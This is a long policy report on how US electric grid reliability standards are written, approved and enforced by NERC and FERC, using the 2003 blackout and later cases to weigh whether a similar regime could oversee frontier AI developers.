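# Grid and telecom reliability rules as a model for frontier AI safety oversight

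## What is reliability regulation, and why is it compared with AI oversight?

Reliability regulation is the part of utility law that requires companies to keep a shared system working and to stop failures from spreading through it. The fullest American example covers the bulk-power system, which includes the high-voltage transmission network and the generation that keeps it stable, but not the local wires that run to houses. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, writes and enforces reliability standards for that system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, approves the standards and oversees their enforcement. Telecom carriers have lighter rules, which require them to report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission. Since 2024, companies and policy researchers have proposed similar arrangements for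 developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what reliability rules are for, and on why an industry that had operated under voluntary rules for thirty years asked Congress to make them mandatory.

### The strands of utility regulation

Utility regulation combines several kinds of control that can exist separately. Rules on entry decide who may operate at all, often by granting one company an exclusive territory. Under price regulation, a public commission sets or approves what the company charges. The duty to serve requires the company to take every customer in its territory on published terms. Reliability rules govern how the company plans, maintains and runs its equipment. The traditional American electric utility was subject to all four at once, so it is easy to assume that they must go together.

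Electricity producers must obey reliability standards even when they compete to sell their power. In the 1990s much of the United States opened generation to competition, and by 2022 independent power producers supplied 46.9 percent of the country's electricity, according to industry data cited in Macey, Welton and Wiseman's *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024). These producers have no captive customers to guarantee that they recover their costs. Yet as FERC describes the law, an approved standard binds the registered users, owners and operators of the transmission system, whatever their business model.

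A competitive firm has more reason to skimp on reliability than a monopoly with guaranteed rates. A traditional utility that spends money on sturdier equipment can recover the cost from its ratepayers and earn a return on it. An independent generator that does the same raises its own costs, and grid operators then call on it less often, as Macey and colleagues point out. The case for a binding rule is therefore, if anything, stronger when prices are not regulated. AI developers set their own prices and compete for customers, so they are much closer to the independent generator than to the traditional utility. Reliability rules for them would not have to include price controls.

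### Why an interconnected grid needs common rules

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) begins its account of the grid with two physical facts that make it hard to run.

The first is that generators must produce electricity at the instant customers use it. When the Task Force wrote, nobody could store electricity economically in large quantities, and batteries have since eased that limit without removing it. The North American grid runs on alternating current at 60 cycles per second. This frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and drops when generation falls short. Large swings make turbines vibrate and can break their blades. If the frequency falls far enough, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers, which engineers call load shedding, to keep the rest of the system from collapsing.

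Second, operators cannot steer the current at reasonable cost. It divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance (roughly, their resistance to alternating current). Suppose two lines join a power station to a city, and the first has half the impedance of the second. The first carries two thirds of the power and the second one third. If the first line fails while supply and demand stay the same, the second immediately carries three times its earlier load. A heavily loaded line heats up, so its metal stretches and the line sags. If it sags into a tree, it short-circuits, protective equipment disconnects it, and its load moves to the remaining lines. This is how a cascade starts, and it can spread from one company's territory into another's. In 2003 North America had about 140 control areas, zones in which a single operator balances supply against demand, and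 most of them belonged to one of two very large connected grids, one in the east and one in the west.

The industry developed the N-1 criterion to guard against this danger. Operators must run the system so that it would survive the sudden loss of its single most important generator or line. When something fails, they must work out what the worst next loss would be and, under the NERC policy of the time, restore the safety margin within 30 minutes. The margin costs money because operators have to run extra generators or send less power down a line than it could carry, and much of the benefit goes to neighbouring systems. The basic argument for common rules is that an operator who lets the margin slip keeps all the savings but shares the risk with everyone else on the network.

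The same interdependence was once an argument for keeping the rules voluntary. One utility's failure could black out a whole region and damage equipment throughout it. Rick Sergel, NERC's president from 2005 to 2009, described the grid as "only as strong as its weakest link". Utilities therefore had reason to monitor one another, and for decades the rules had no other enforcement.

### Voluntary rules and the attempt to replace them

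An informal committee of utilities began writing voluntary operating guides in 1962. The Great Northeast Blackout of 1965 showed how far a failure could spread, and in 1968, following recommendations from the Federal Power Commission, the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC. First and Faugust (2025), two FERC lawyers writing in their own names, recount this history in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. They say the Council drew up voluntary reliability criteria from those its member organizations submitted, and relied on peer pressure for compliance. Congress responded to New York City's July 1977 blackout with a law that let the federal government propose standards, but only voluntary ones. According to NERC's list of milestones, the government never used this authority.

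Competition did more than either blackout to undermine the voluntary system. Utilities that had planned the grid together now had to share it with rivals, and a firm that spent money on the grid's shared safety margin could lose business to one that did not. A Department of Energy task force convened in January 1997 to study the problem. By the end of that year, NERC's own panel had recommended that NERC become a body with authority to enforce mandatory standards under federal oversight. The task force largely agreed.

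Both borrowed their design from the securities industry, where the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises self-regulatory organizations (SROs), such as stock exchanges, that write rules for their own members and punish violations. NERC led the drafting of a bill that would make it an SRO. The drafters disagreed about the role of regional bodies and the balance between state and federal power, but NERC's board approved a consensus text on February 1, 1999. Investor-owned utilities, public power companies, rural cooperatives, large industrial customers and the energy trader Enron all supported it. Members of Congress introduced several bills containing the text over the next few years, but none passed.

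The industry had asked for binding rules and agreed on their wording more than four years before the disaster usually credited for them.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The August 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy, on a hot afternoon that its operators considered ordinary. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force later reconstructed the events almost minute by minute.

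At about 12:15, a monitoring program at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's region, began giving bad results because it lacked the correct status of one power line. An analyst turned off the program's automatic timer to find the fault and fixed it, but forgot to turn the timer back on before going to lunch. At 13:31, Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generating unit on Lake Erie, shut down. Two other large units that normally supported the Cleveland area were already out of service, and FirstEnergy did not check whether its system could withstand another loss. At 14:02, a line in southern Ohio hit a tree and went out. The outage hardly affected FirstEnergy's power flows, but nobody entered it in MISO's model, so the monitoring program failed again after staff restarted it.

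Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The main server hosting it failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. The company's computer staff knew of the failures and were working on them, but the grid operators did not realize for more than an hour that their alarms had stopped. They assumed that no alarms meant no problems. When neighbouring companies called to report trouble on FirstEnergy's lines, the operators checked the reports against out-of-date information on their screens and discounted them.

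At 15:05 the first of three FirstEnergy 345-kilovolt lines failed. All three failed after touching trees that the company had let grow too tall beneath them, and the loads on the key lines were still within normal ratings when the failures began. From 15:05 the system no longer met the N-1 criterion, and nobody at FirstEnergy knew it. In the Task Force's simulations, losing that first line would have left no overloads above emergency limits if the Eastlake 5 generator had been running, which suggests how thin the margin had become.

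By around 15:46, FirstEnergy, MISO and the neighbouring utilities had begun to see the danger. The only remedy left was to cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron who were drawing at least 1,500 megawatts. Nobody tried this, and the Task Force thought it might already have been too late. The smaller 138-kilovolt lines were failing under the diverted load. At 16:06 the overloaded Sammis-Star line, the remaining 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the east, disconnected, and its load shifted immediately to lines in adjoining areas. Lines and generators then disconnected automatically, one after another, to avoid damage. By 16:12 parts of the northeastern United States and Canada had split into separate electrical islands.

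The blackout affected an area with an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy had not understood the weaknesses of its own system, its operators had lost track of the system's condition, the company had let trees grow too close to its power lines, and the regional organizations had not given effective help. NERC identified seven violations of its standards, four by FirstEnergy and three by the regional coordinators, but it could not fine anyone for them. Nor did a company that failed one of NERC's audits have to correct the fault.

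The Task Force wrote that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted" the start of the blackout. Clear standards mattered as much as mandatory compliance. NERC's standards contained no defined requirements for managing trees, the common cause of the three line failures, so a power to fine would have covered the seven violations but not the failure to manage trees. Other standards were vague enough for FirstEnergy to interpret them as allowing its own inadequate practices. NERC and the industry had known that some of the standards lacked detail, but had been slow to fix them.

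### From blackout to binding law

The Task Force made 46 recommendations and said the most important was for Congress to pass the reliability provisions already before it. The Energy Policy Act, which became law on August 8, 2005, added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act. This section lets FERC certify a single organization to write and enforce reliability standards under FERC's supervision. First and Faugust describe the text as NERC's consensus language "almost verbatim". Over eighteen months FERC, which until then had mainly regulated energy markets, set up a reliability office, certified NERC as the organization and approved a first set of 83 standards. From June 18, 2007, violators faced fines of up to $1 million a day, according to ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007).

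The 2005 law gave legal force and a federal supervisor to an organization that already had technical standards, staff and some knowledge of its own failures. The first operating guides had come out forty-five years earlier.

### Safety and continuity

Proposals to apply this arrangement to AI combine two kinds of duty. The first is safety, which means not causing serious harm to customers or to people who never used the product. The second is continuity of service, which means keeping the service running for those who depend on it, or at least restoring it within a set time.

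Grid standards mostly aim to keep the power on, and they seldom need to separate that aim from preventing harm, because losing power is itself a grave harm. When Texas and parts of the Midwest and Southeast lost power during a winter storm in February 2021, people died from hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and house fires, and medical equipment failed in patients' homes. Macey and colleagues cite a Texas state estimate of at least 210 deaths from the storm.

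A frontier model can cause harm while the service is working perfectly. If a developer discovers that people are using its newest model to break into company networks, and that its safeguards do not stop them, the safe course is to withdraw the model or limit what it can do. But a hospital that relies on the model to sort referrals, or a software firm whose only product is built on it, would then lose service through no fault of its own. Fining the developer for every hour of outage would give it a reason to delay, but requiring instant withdrawal without considering these users would shift the harm from the companies under attack to them.

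Grid operators face a version of this choice whenever they shed load, deliberately cutting off some customers so that the rest keep power. The failure to disconnect 1,500 megawatts in Ohio shows the harm that hesitating can cause. The Task Force recommended shielding operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. An AI rule could copy that by settling in advance who may cut service and on what grounds, then protecting the person who does it. The decision would still be harder for an AI developer. A grid operator gives up some electricity to save more, and can measure both in megawatts. A developer who withdraws a model gives up a service whose value is plain to its users, in order to prevent a harm that might never have happened and that nobody can measure in the same units.

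The grid model is attractive because frontier AI may meet the conditions under which an industry can regulate itself. Macey and colleagues draw three such conditions from the legal literature: the industry knows things that outside regulators do not, its members have reason to police one another, and its goals match the public's or something holds it to account when they differ. Frontier AI seems to meet the first, since the companies that train these models hold much of the knowledge about how they behave. The second has a precedent in nuclear power, where every operator has an interest in its rivals' safety because one catastrophic accident could ruin the whole industry. An AI developer might reasonably fear the same. Federal supervision is meant to supply the third. Section 215 is also an example of how to turn an industry's voluntary rules into law without taking control of its prices.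 The example is somewhat awkward, though, because Macey and colleagues argue that all three conditions have eroded on the grid itself since competition arrived.

The main doubt is what an AI standard would measure. By 2003 grid engineers agreed on what a failure was, and they could calculate whether the system would survive the loss of a given line. An auditor can check that calculation and whether an operator restored the margin in 30 minutes. Frontier developers have no comparably settled account of the ways a model can do serious harm, and no calculation that shows whether it will stay safe when one safeguard fails. One company's faulty model also does not overload a rival's the way a fallen line overloads the next, so it is less obvious which failures common rules should stop from spreading. A body that can impose fines but has nothing firm to measure could easily end up enforcing paperwork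 requirements. Even NERC, which could rely on the physics of the grid, had this problem to some extent. In 2004 the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force complained that NERC's standards were "frequently administrative and technical rather than results-oriented".

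## How is a grid reliability standard written, approved and enforced?

In Section 215, Congress settled who may write and enforce reliability rules but left the engineering, including any rules about trees, alarms or safety margins, to the industry. Under the statute, a private body drafts each standard and a federal agency approves it, so neither can bring a standard into force alone.

### Who must comply, and with what

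The law binds "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system. These include city-owned utilities, federal power agencies and many rural cooperatives, which FERC otherwise has little power to regulate. The law does not cover Alaska and Hawaii, which are not connected to the continental grid.

For most of the law's history, the word "users" had little practical effect. NERC wrote its standards for the companies that plan and run the grid, and mentioned customers mainly as demand to forecast. A July 2026 order on data centers may be FERC's first step towards regulating a class of electricity consumers directly, according to National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026).

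The duty is narrower than the word "reliability" suggests. Section 215 defines reliable operation as running equipment within its thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance, such as a cyberattack or the unexpected loss of a component, does not lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. A blown transformer that blacks out only one neighbourhood is a matter for the local utility and its state regulator.

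Congress also barred NERC and FERC from using Section 215 to order a company to build a power plant or a transmission line. They also may not set standards for adequacy, which means having enough capacity to meet demand. NERC's *Rules of Procedure* repeat the ban on adequacy standards. NERC must assess adequacy periodically, so it can warn that a region will run short of power, but it cannot make anyone act on the warning. The states keep their authority over adequacy, as long as their actions are consistent with the federal standards. If NERC or an affected company alleges a conflict, FERC has 90 days to decide.

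The same clause bars standards for the "safety of electric facilities or services". This omission is tolerable for the grid because other laws cover electrocution and fire, and preventing cascading outages already prevents a great deal of harm. But an AI law that followed Section 215 closely would leave out safety, the duty that matters most for frontier models.

### Conditions for the private body

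To be certified, an applicant must show FERC that it can develop and enforce standards that provide an adequate level of reliability. It must also be independent of the companies it regulates while giving them and other stakeholders fair representation in choosing its directors. NERC reconciles these competing requirements by letting the industry vote on drafts and giving the final decision to a board of trustees with no ties to the companies.

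To be certified, the organization must also have impartial rules for imposing penalties, a balance of interests in its committees, and public notice and comment on its standards. It must seek recognition in Canada and Mexico, because the connected grids cross both borders. Congress stated in a separate provision of the 2005 act that certification does not make the organization a government agency.

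FERC continues to supervise NERC after certifying it. NERC cannot change its own rules without FERC's approval, and FERC can propose changes that NERC has not asked for. If NERC or one of its regional bodies fails to carry out an order, FERC can take action against it directly.

The law requires NERC to spread its charges equitably "among end users". NERC bills the companies that deliver power in proportion to how much electricity their customers use, and those companies pass the cost on. Alcoa, an aluminium producer whose smelters use a lot of electricity, challenged this formula in court, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld FERC's approval of it in 2009. FERC (2026) still cites the ruling when it describes NERC's certification.

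The charges are compulsory, so a utility cannot weaken NERC by withholding its contribution, as a member of a voluntary club could. FERC approves NERC's budget every year. Under a 2013 settlement with FERC's enforcement office, NERC reports its actual spending against the budget, and NERC (2025) lists such a report among its filings for that year.

### What FERC can do with a draft

FERC may approve a standard if it finds the text just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's expertise on technical content, but it may not defer to NERC on competition. This exception guards against companies using their votes on standards to pass technical requirements that could raise a rival's costs.

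If FERC disapproves any part of a standard, it must remand the standard (send it back to NERC). FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter and can reject one draft after another, but it cannot write or correct the text itself. While the two disagree, the old standard stays in force, or if there was none, the matter has no standard.

FERC often approves a standard and, in the same order, directs NERC to improve it, so that the industry has a binding rule while NERC works on a better one.

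### Drafting and voting

Anyone may propose a standard by submitting a written request that describes a reliability problem and the scope of the proposed rule. If NERC's standards committee accepts the request, a team made up largely of industry engineers and compliance staff writes a draft, publishes it for comment and answers the comments. People and organizations that have joined the ballot pool for that standard then vote. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) forbids financial barriers to taking part and bars any two interest groups from dominating the process.

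The voters belong to ten segments:

1. transmission owners
2. regional grid operators
3. utilities that serve customers
4. utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines
5. generators
6. power marketers
7. large customers
8. small customers
9. government bodies
10. regional reliability organizations

NERC (2008) reported to FERC that a draft standard needs responses from at least 75 percent of the ballot pool, counting abstentions, and two thirds of the weighted vote in favour. Under the 2008 procedure, a single "no" vote with comments required a second ballot.

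To calculate the weighted vote, NERC divides each segment's "yes" votes by its total of "yes" and "no" votes, then averages the fractions across the segments that cast such votes. In one hypothetical ballot from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 480 of 496 voters respond. The transmission owners vote 200 to 40 in favour, which gives 0.833. The grid operators vote 8 to 2 in favour, which gives 0.800, so their ten votes count for almost as much as the transmission owners' 240. The generators vote 10 to 7 against, which gives 0.412. The fractions for all eight voting segments add up to 5.491, so the average is 0.686. The draft passes narrowly, although it would have received 75 percent in a plain head count.

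Customers have no influence on that result, because the only large customer in the pool abstains and none of the ten small customers returns a ballot. If all ten segments vote at full weight, the first six, whose members own, run or trade on the grid, have 60 percent of the vote and need some outside support to pass a standard. Without the two customer segments, their share rises to 75 percent and they can pass one alone, and they can block one in either case.

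Some drafts pass easily. In July 2026, a revised standard on keeping solar, wind and battery plants connected during disturbances won 88.12 percent approval. The New York State Reliability Council opposed it and recorded the result in its *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

A draft that passes the vote goes to NERC's board for adoption. The agenda for the board's mid-2026 meeting listed three standards for adoption, on event reporting, physical security and the monitoring of internal computer networks (NERC, 2026). If the voters fail to agree on a standard that FERC has ordered, the board can take control of the process, as it did in 2024 with the previous version of the solar, wind and battery standard. The industry is therefore least able to block a standard when FERC has already ordered it and set a deadline.

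After adoption, NERC files the standard with FERC, whose review can take a few weeks or more than a year. NERC submitted one cybersecurity standard on December 20, 2024, and FERC's rule on it appeared in the Federal Register on March 24, 2026.

### The tree-trimming standard

FAC-003 governs trees and other vegetation near power lines. Such vegetation caused all three line failures that set off the 2003 blackout. According to NERC, regulators approved the first version in April 2007. NERC's board adopted a second version in November 2011, and FERC approved it sixteen months later. FERC's *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013) explains that the second version put minimum clearance distances into the text of the standard and required utilities to inspect their lines every year.

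FERC was not satisfied that the distances were right. NERC had calculated them with the Gallet equation, which estimates how far electricity at a given voltage can jump through air. One input, the gap factor, depends on the shapes of the objects on either side of the gap. FERC approved the standard but told NERC to test the gap factor, and *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* sets out NERC's plan for doing so.

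The Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research organization, ran the tests between April 2014 and May 2015. It found that flashovers were most likely where trees with wide canopies grew directly beneath a line. The results supported lowering NERC's gap factor from 1.3 to 1.0, which increased the required distance at every alternating-current voltage in the table. FERC approved the corrected distances in April 2016, just over three years after ordering the tests. Until then, the binding standard had allowed trees closer to the lines than the evidence later justified. An agency that could write standards itself might have imposed a wider margin immediately, but without tests it would have had to guess how wide to make it.

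FERC also objected to the risk factor for one requirement, and NERC's board raised it from Medium to High within seven weeks. NERC's board adopted the current version, FAC-003-5, in May 2021. FERC approved it in March 2022, and it took effect on April 1, 2024.

NERC's standard, *Transmission Vegetation Management*, begins by defining which lines it covers. It applies to overhead lines that operate at 200 kilovolts or more, including some that connect power stations to the grid. It covers lower-voltage lines only if planners expect their loss to cause instability or cascading failures, or if they form part of a major transfer path in the West. The three Ohio lines that failed in 2003 ran at 345 kilovolts, so the current standard would have applied to them.

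Under Requirement 1, the central duty, the owner must keep vegetation outside the minimum clearance distance while the line is running within its limits. For a 345-kilovolt line, that distance rises from 4.3 feet near sea level to 5.7 feet on the highest terrain, because thin air insulates less well. The requirement exempts events beyond the owner's control, such as tornadoes, floods and major storms.

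Each requirement has a measure, which describes the evidence an owner can use to show compliance. Each requirement also has a violation risk factor of Lower, Medium or High, based on how much a breach could endanger the grid. The violation severity level indicates how far a particular owner fell short.

| Requirement | The owner's duty | Risk factor | Severity of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Keep vegetation outside the clearance distance | High | High if it comes too close without causing a sustained outage; Severe if it causes one |
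| R3 | Keep written procedures that allow for the movement of lines and the growth of plants | Lower | Severe if there are no procedures |
| R4 | Warn the control center, without intentional delay, of vegetation likely to cause a fault at any moment | Medium | High for a deliberately late warning; Severe for none |
| R5 | Take corrective action when something, such as a court order, prevents planned work | Medium | Severe if the owner takes none |
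| R6 | Inspect every line at least once each calendar year, at intervals of no more than 18 months | Medium | Lower if the owner misses 5 percent or less; Severe above 15 percent |
| R7 | Complete the annual vegetation work plan | Medium | Lower if 5 percent or less is unfinished; Severe above 15 percent |

R2 is vacant. The remaining six requirements partly address the Task Force's complaint that NERC's standards were more administrative than results-oriented. Among them, the written procedures have the lowest risk factor and the physical result has the highest. A utility violates R1 if a branch grows to within four feet of a 345-kilovolt line, even if its paperwork is excellent.

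However, R1 is stricter than the evidence required to show compliance with it. An owner may offer records confirming that nobody observed a branch inside the limit, or just a dated attestation. An auditor who accepts either is trusting that the owner's inspectors looked properly. The owner must also send its regional body a quarterly report on sustained outages caused by vegetation, which the auditor can check against the attestation. But these reports don't cover trees that have come too close to a line without yet touching it.

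### Attempts to speed up the process

By 2025 NERC had concluded that its procedure was too slow. In *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, Mark Henry, chief engineer at Texas RE, the regional enforcement body for most of Texas, traces this conclusion to trouble with the 2024 projects on cold-weather preparation and on inverter-based resources (mostly solar, wind and batteries). He adds that NERC had long struggled to keep up with cybersecurity and new technology. A board resolution in February 2025 led to a task force that reviewed how NERC starts, drafts and ballots its standards.

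The board accepted the task force's recommendations in February 2026. Under them, NERC would decide twice a year which projects came first and would draw its drafters from standing pools of experts. The recommendations also include simpler balloting and a faster route for urgent standards (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*). Carrying them out required changes to NERC's own rules, which had to go through the same process the reform was meant to shorten. NERC opened the revised manual for 60 days of comment on August 26 and scheduled the ballot for October 16 to 26 (Texas RE, 2026).

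Meanwhile, NERC was moving much faster on data centers. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered it to file standards for "computational loads", meaning sites whose demand comes from servers and other computing equipment, and to create a way of registering the companies responsible. Both were due by December 31, with a plan for further standards due by March 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026).

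FERC was concerned that such sites can change their demand almost instantly, which disturbs voltage on the surrounding grid. NERC had already drawn up a timetable, and FERC made it mandatory. "This schedule NERC has proposed is not optional," FERC chairman Laura Swett said, as quoted in POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

The proposed standards had passed their final ballot by October 15. They would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

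Four months from order to filing is quick, given that the same process took three years to correct a table of distances. But NERC had set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published its first white paper on their risks in July 2025, so the drafters could draw on nearly two years of work. The timetable shows how fast NERC can turn finished analysis into a standard under a federal deadline, but it is weaker evidence of how fast such a body could act on a newly discovered risk.

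These standards cover the electricity a data center draws. A frontier developer that runs its own large site may soon have to answer to NERC for sudden changes in the site's power demand, but NERC would still have no authority over how the models running there behave.

### From violation to penalty

Enforcement depends on registration. NERC registers companies by function, such as owning transmission lines or operating generators, and a company's functions determine which standards apply to it. NERC had to create new categories to cover data centers. A notice in a presentation by the grid operator PJM (2026) names them Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator.

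NERC delegates most inspection work to six regional entities, which audit registered companies, make spot checks and investigate disturbances. Section 215 allows this delegation only if the regional entity has an independent board, a board balanced among stakeholders, or a combination of the two.

Suppose an inspector for an Ohio utility finds a branch three feet from a live 345-kilovolt line, and no outage has occurred. The utility has violated R1 at the High severity level. If a fault looks likely at any moment, it must also warn the control center without intentional delay. The utility will probably report the violation to its regional entity, since an auditor might find the records later and companies that report their own violations can expect more lenient treatment.

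The regional entity establishes the facts and assesses how much danger the branch posed to the wider grid. The utility submits a mitigation plan. Besides cutting the branch, the utility should explain in the plan why earlier inspections missed the problem and how it will prevent a recurrence. The regional entity then checks that the utility has done the work. If the entity proposes a fine, the utility can settle or ask for a hearing.

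NERC reviews any penalty and files a notice of it with FERC, along with the record of the case. The penalty cannot take effect before the 31st day after the filing. The utility has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. A review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. FERC may uphold the penalty, change it, cancel it or return the case to NERC. A utility that still objects can ask FERC to reconsider and then go to a federal court of appeals.

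FERC can also bypass this chain. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it may penalize a company directly or order it to comply, even if the company is only about to commit a violation. This lets FERC act when it thinks NERC or a regional entity has been too slow or too lenient.

### How large the penalties are

Section 215 requires any penalty to bear "a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and to take account of the company's efforts to fix the violation promptly. It sets no dollar limit. The limit comes from FERC's general penalty powers elsewhere in the Federal Power Act, and inflation adjustments had raised it from $1 million to $1,584,648 per violation per day by 2025.

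Under NERC's sanction guidelines, the enforcer uses the violation's risk factor and severity level to find a starting penalty range. The penalty therefore starts near the top if a tree causes an outage on a major line, and much lower if a utility misses 4 percent of its annual inspections. The enforcer then considers how long the violation lasted, the company's record, and whether the company reported the violation itself and cooperated, and raises the penalty if the company concealed the violation.

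The best-known case under the mandatory regime followed a blackout in South Florida on February 26, 2008. An engineer at Florida Power and Light had switched off protective equipment at a substation near Miami while looking for a fault. FERC and NERC investigated together, and in October 2009 FERC approved a $25 million settlement in which the company did not admit to any violation. The company paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and agreed to spend the other $5 million on improving reliability.

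In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against a company for 127 violations of NERC's cybersecurity standards. The penalty averaged less than $79,000 per violation, a small fraction of what the law allows for a single day of violation. NERC withheld the company's name on security grounds, so customers could not learn from the filing that their utility had been penalized.

Since 2020, FAC-003, the tree standard, has had the highest average penalty per violation of any standard outside cybersecurity, according to *Enforcement Explained* by ReliabilityFirst, the regional entity that covers much of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic. Enforcers have also judged FAC-003 violations to be a serious risk more often than violations of any other standard outside cybersecurity.

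Most violations of NERC's standards end without a fine. If a violation posed minimal risk to the grid and the company corrects it, the regional entity can close the case as a "compliance exception". The entity still records the violation and can check the correction, and NERC and FERC can review its decision.

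## Has mandatory regulation made the grid more reliable?

Since NERC's standards became binding in June 2007, North America has had no blackout on the scale of August 2003. This is encouraging, but blackouts of that size were also rare before the standards. The worst failure of the period, in Texas in February 2021, came from a hazard that investigators had described ten years earlier but no binding standard yet covered. The standards seem to work reasonably well against the hazards they cover, but they have often been slow to cover new ones.

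### What the yearly figures show

NERC reviews the grid's performance every year. One simple measure is the number of hours in which operators deliberately cut off firm customers (those who have not agreed to interruptions). NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives this number for five years.

| Year | Hours of deliberate cuts | Energy not supplied (gigawatt-hours) | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
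| 2020 | 22.4 | 828.1 | Heatwave and wildfires in California; Hurricane Laura |
| 2021 | 70.5 | 1,015.5 | February cold in Texas and nearby states |
| 2022 | 56.5 | 96.2 | June heatwave; Winter Storm Elliott |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Generator failures in the West |

Even in 2021, the undelivered energy was only about 0.02 percent of the year's total. Most of the loss occurred in a few states over a few days, so the annual share is a poor measure of the harm.

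The 2003 blackout began on transmission lines. For 2024, NERC gave a "stable" rating to the number of transmission failures that cut off customers' power, excluding those caused by weather. It recorded one large disturbance unrelated to weather in 2022, one in 2024 and none in the other three years covered. Incorrect operations of the equipment that disconnects faulty lines are now less frequent, though human error still accounted for 43 percent of them in 2024.

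Control-room software still fails, as FirstEnergy's alarms did. Between 2020 and 2024, companies reported 231 cases in which operators lost some function of their monitoring and control systems for more than 30 minutes, most often because of software problems. In one case, a misconfigured time server left a company with no monitoring or control. Even so, these systems were available 99.992 percent of the time. NERC shares the lessons from such failures with other companies.

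The grid stayed reliable overall in 2025, and conventional power plants performed better in the year's hardest winter week, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). But over the whole year, the share of conventional capacity lost to unplanned failures rose to 9.2 percent, from the usual 7 to 8 percent. Most large coal units are over 40 years old, and Utility Dive (2026) reports that neither they nor large gas plants were built for the frequent starts and stops that many now have to make. NERC can warn about this but cannot order replacements.

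### Why the standards cannot take all the credit

Deliberate cuts fell from 70.5 hours to almost none, but this may not be because of regulation. Six heatwaves, fires and storms account for nearly all the hours in the table, so a mild year can bring the total to zero even if no one has done a better job.

However, 2024 was not mild. Five major hurricanes and two significant winter storms struck. Earlier storms of similar size had forced operators to cut off customers, but none of these did. John Moura, who directs reliability assessment at NERC, said this was largely because of "industry efforts". This comparison is better evidence than the raw trend because the storms were of similar size. But it is NERC's judgment of an industry it regulates, and deliberate cuts are only part of the damage. The table leaves out the more than 4.7 million customers who lost power when Hurricanes Helene and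 Milton wrecked transmission and local lines.

There is no good baseline either. The standards took effect across the continental United States on the same day, so there was no comparable American grid without them, and NERC's five-year series starts thirteen years later. The absence of another blackout like the one in 2003 is also hard to interpret. If blackouts like those of 1965 and 2003 came once every 20 years on average and the standards had no effect, there would still be about a 39 percent chance of going 19 years without one.

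Macey and colleagues, however, cite a longer series in which major American outages increased tenfold between the mid-1980s and 2012, a period that includes the first five years of binding rules. Most outages occur on local lines, which NERC does not regulate, so neither this trend nor the recent improvement is much evidence of whether its standards work.

Mandatory standards were one of several factors credited with the grid's performance in the winter of 2026. FERC (2026), in its joint review with NERC, reported no significant disruption to the electric or gas systems during Winter Storm Fern, which lasted 19 days. The two bodies credited NERC's cold-weather standards, lessons from earlier storms, early commitments to have generators ready, better preparation and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26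 winter storms*, adds transfers of power between regions. Outages fell compared with earlier storms such as those of 2021 and 2022, but FERC's summary describes generator outages during Fern as comparable in size to those of January 2025.

Some luck also helped, because Fern was less cold than forecast and widespread school and business closures reduced demand. Operators still declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, one step from cutting off customers. NERC's president, Jim Robb, told Congress that the storm was "a near-miss event", as quoted in Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* (2026).

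The argument for the standards therefore depends more on the known causes of past failures than on the totals. Trees, poorly monitored lines and missing safety margins caused the 2003 blackout, and utilities now have binding duties covering all three. These duties have probably helped, but the published figures can't be used to measure how much.

### The Texas outages of February 2021

Cold weather in Texas and nearby states disabled 61,305 megawatts of generation in February 2021, according to Power Magazine. Operators cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand to save the rest of the grid. This was the largest deliberate power cut in American history and more than fifteen times what FirstEnergy's operators failed to shed in 2003. According to Energy Central (2026), 4.5 million customers were affected. Texas counted at least 210 deaths, and other estimates run as high as 700. The state comptroller's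 report, which Macey and colleagues cite for the deaths, estimated the economic cost at $80 billion to $130 billion.

The operators succeeded if judged only by Section 215's definition of reliable operation, which concerns instability and cascading failures. They prevented the grid from collapsing by cutting off people's power. The supply of power failed, and the law leaves supply mostly to the states. But whether an existing plant keeps running in a frost also depends on how its owner maintains and operates it, and NERC can write standards for that.

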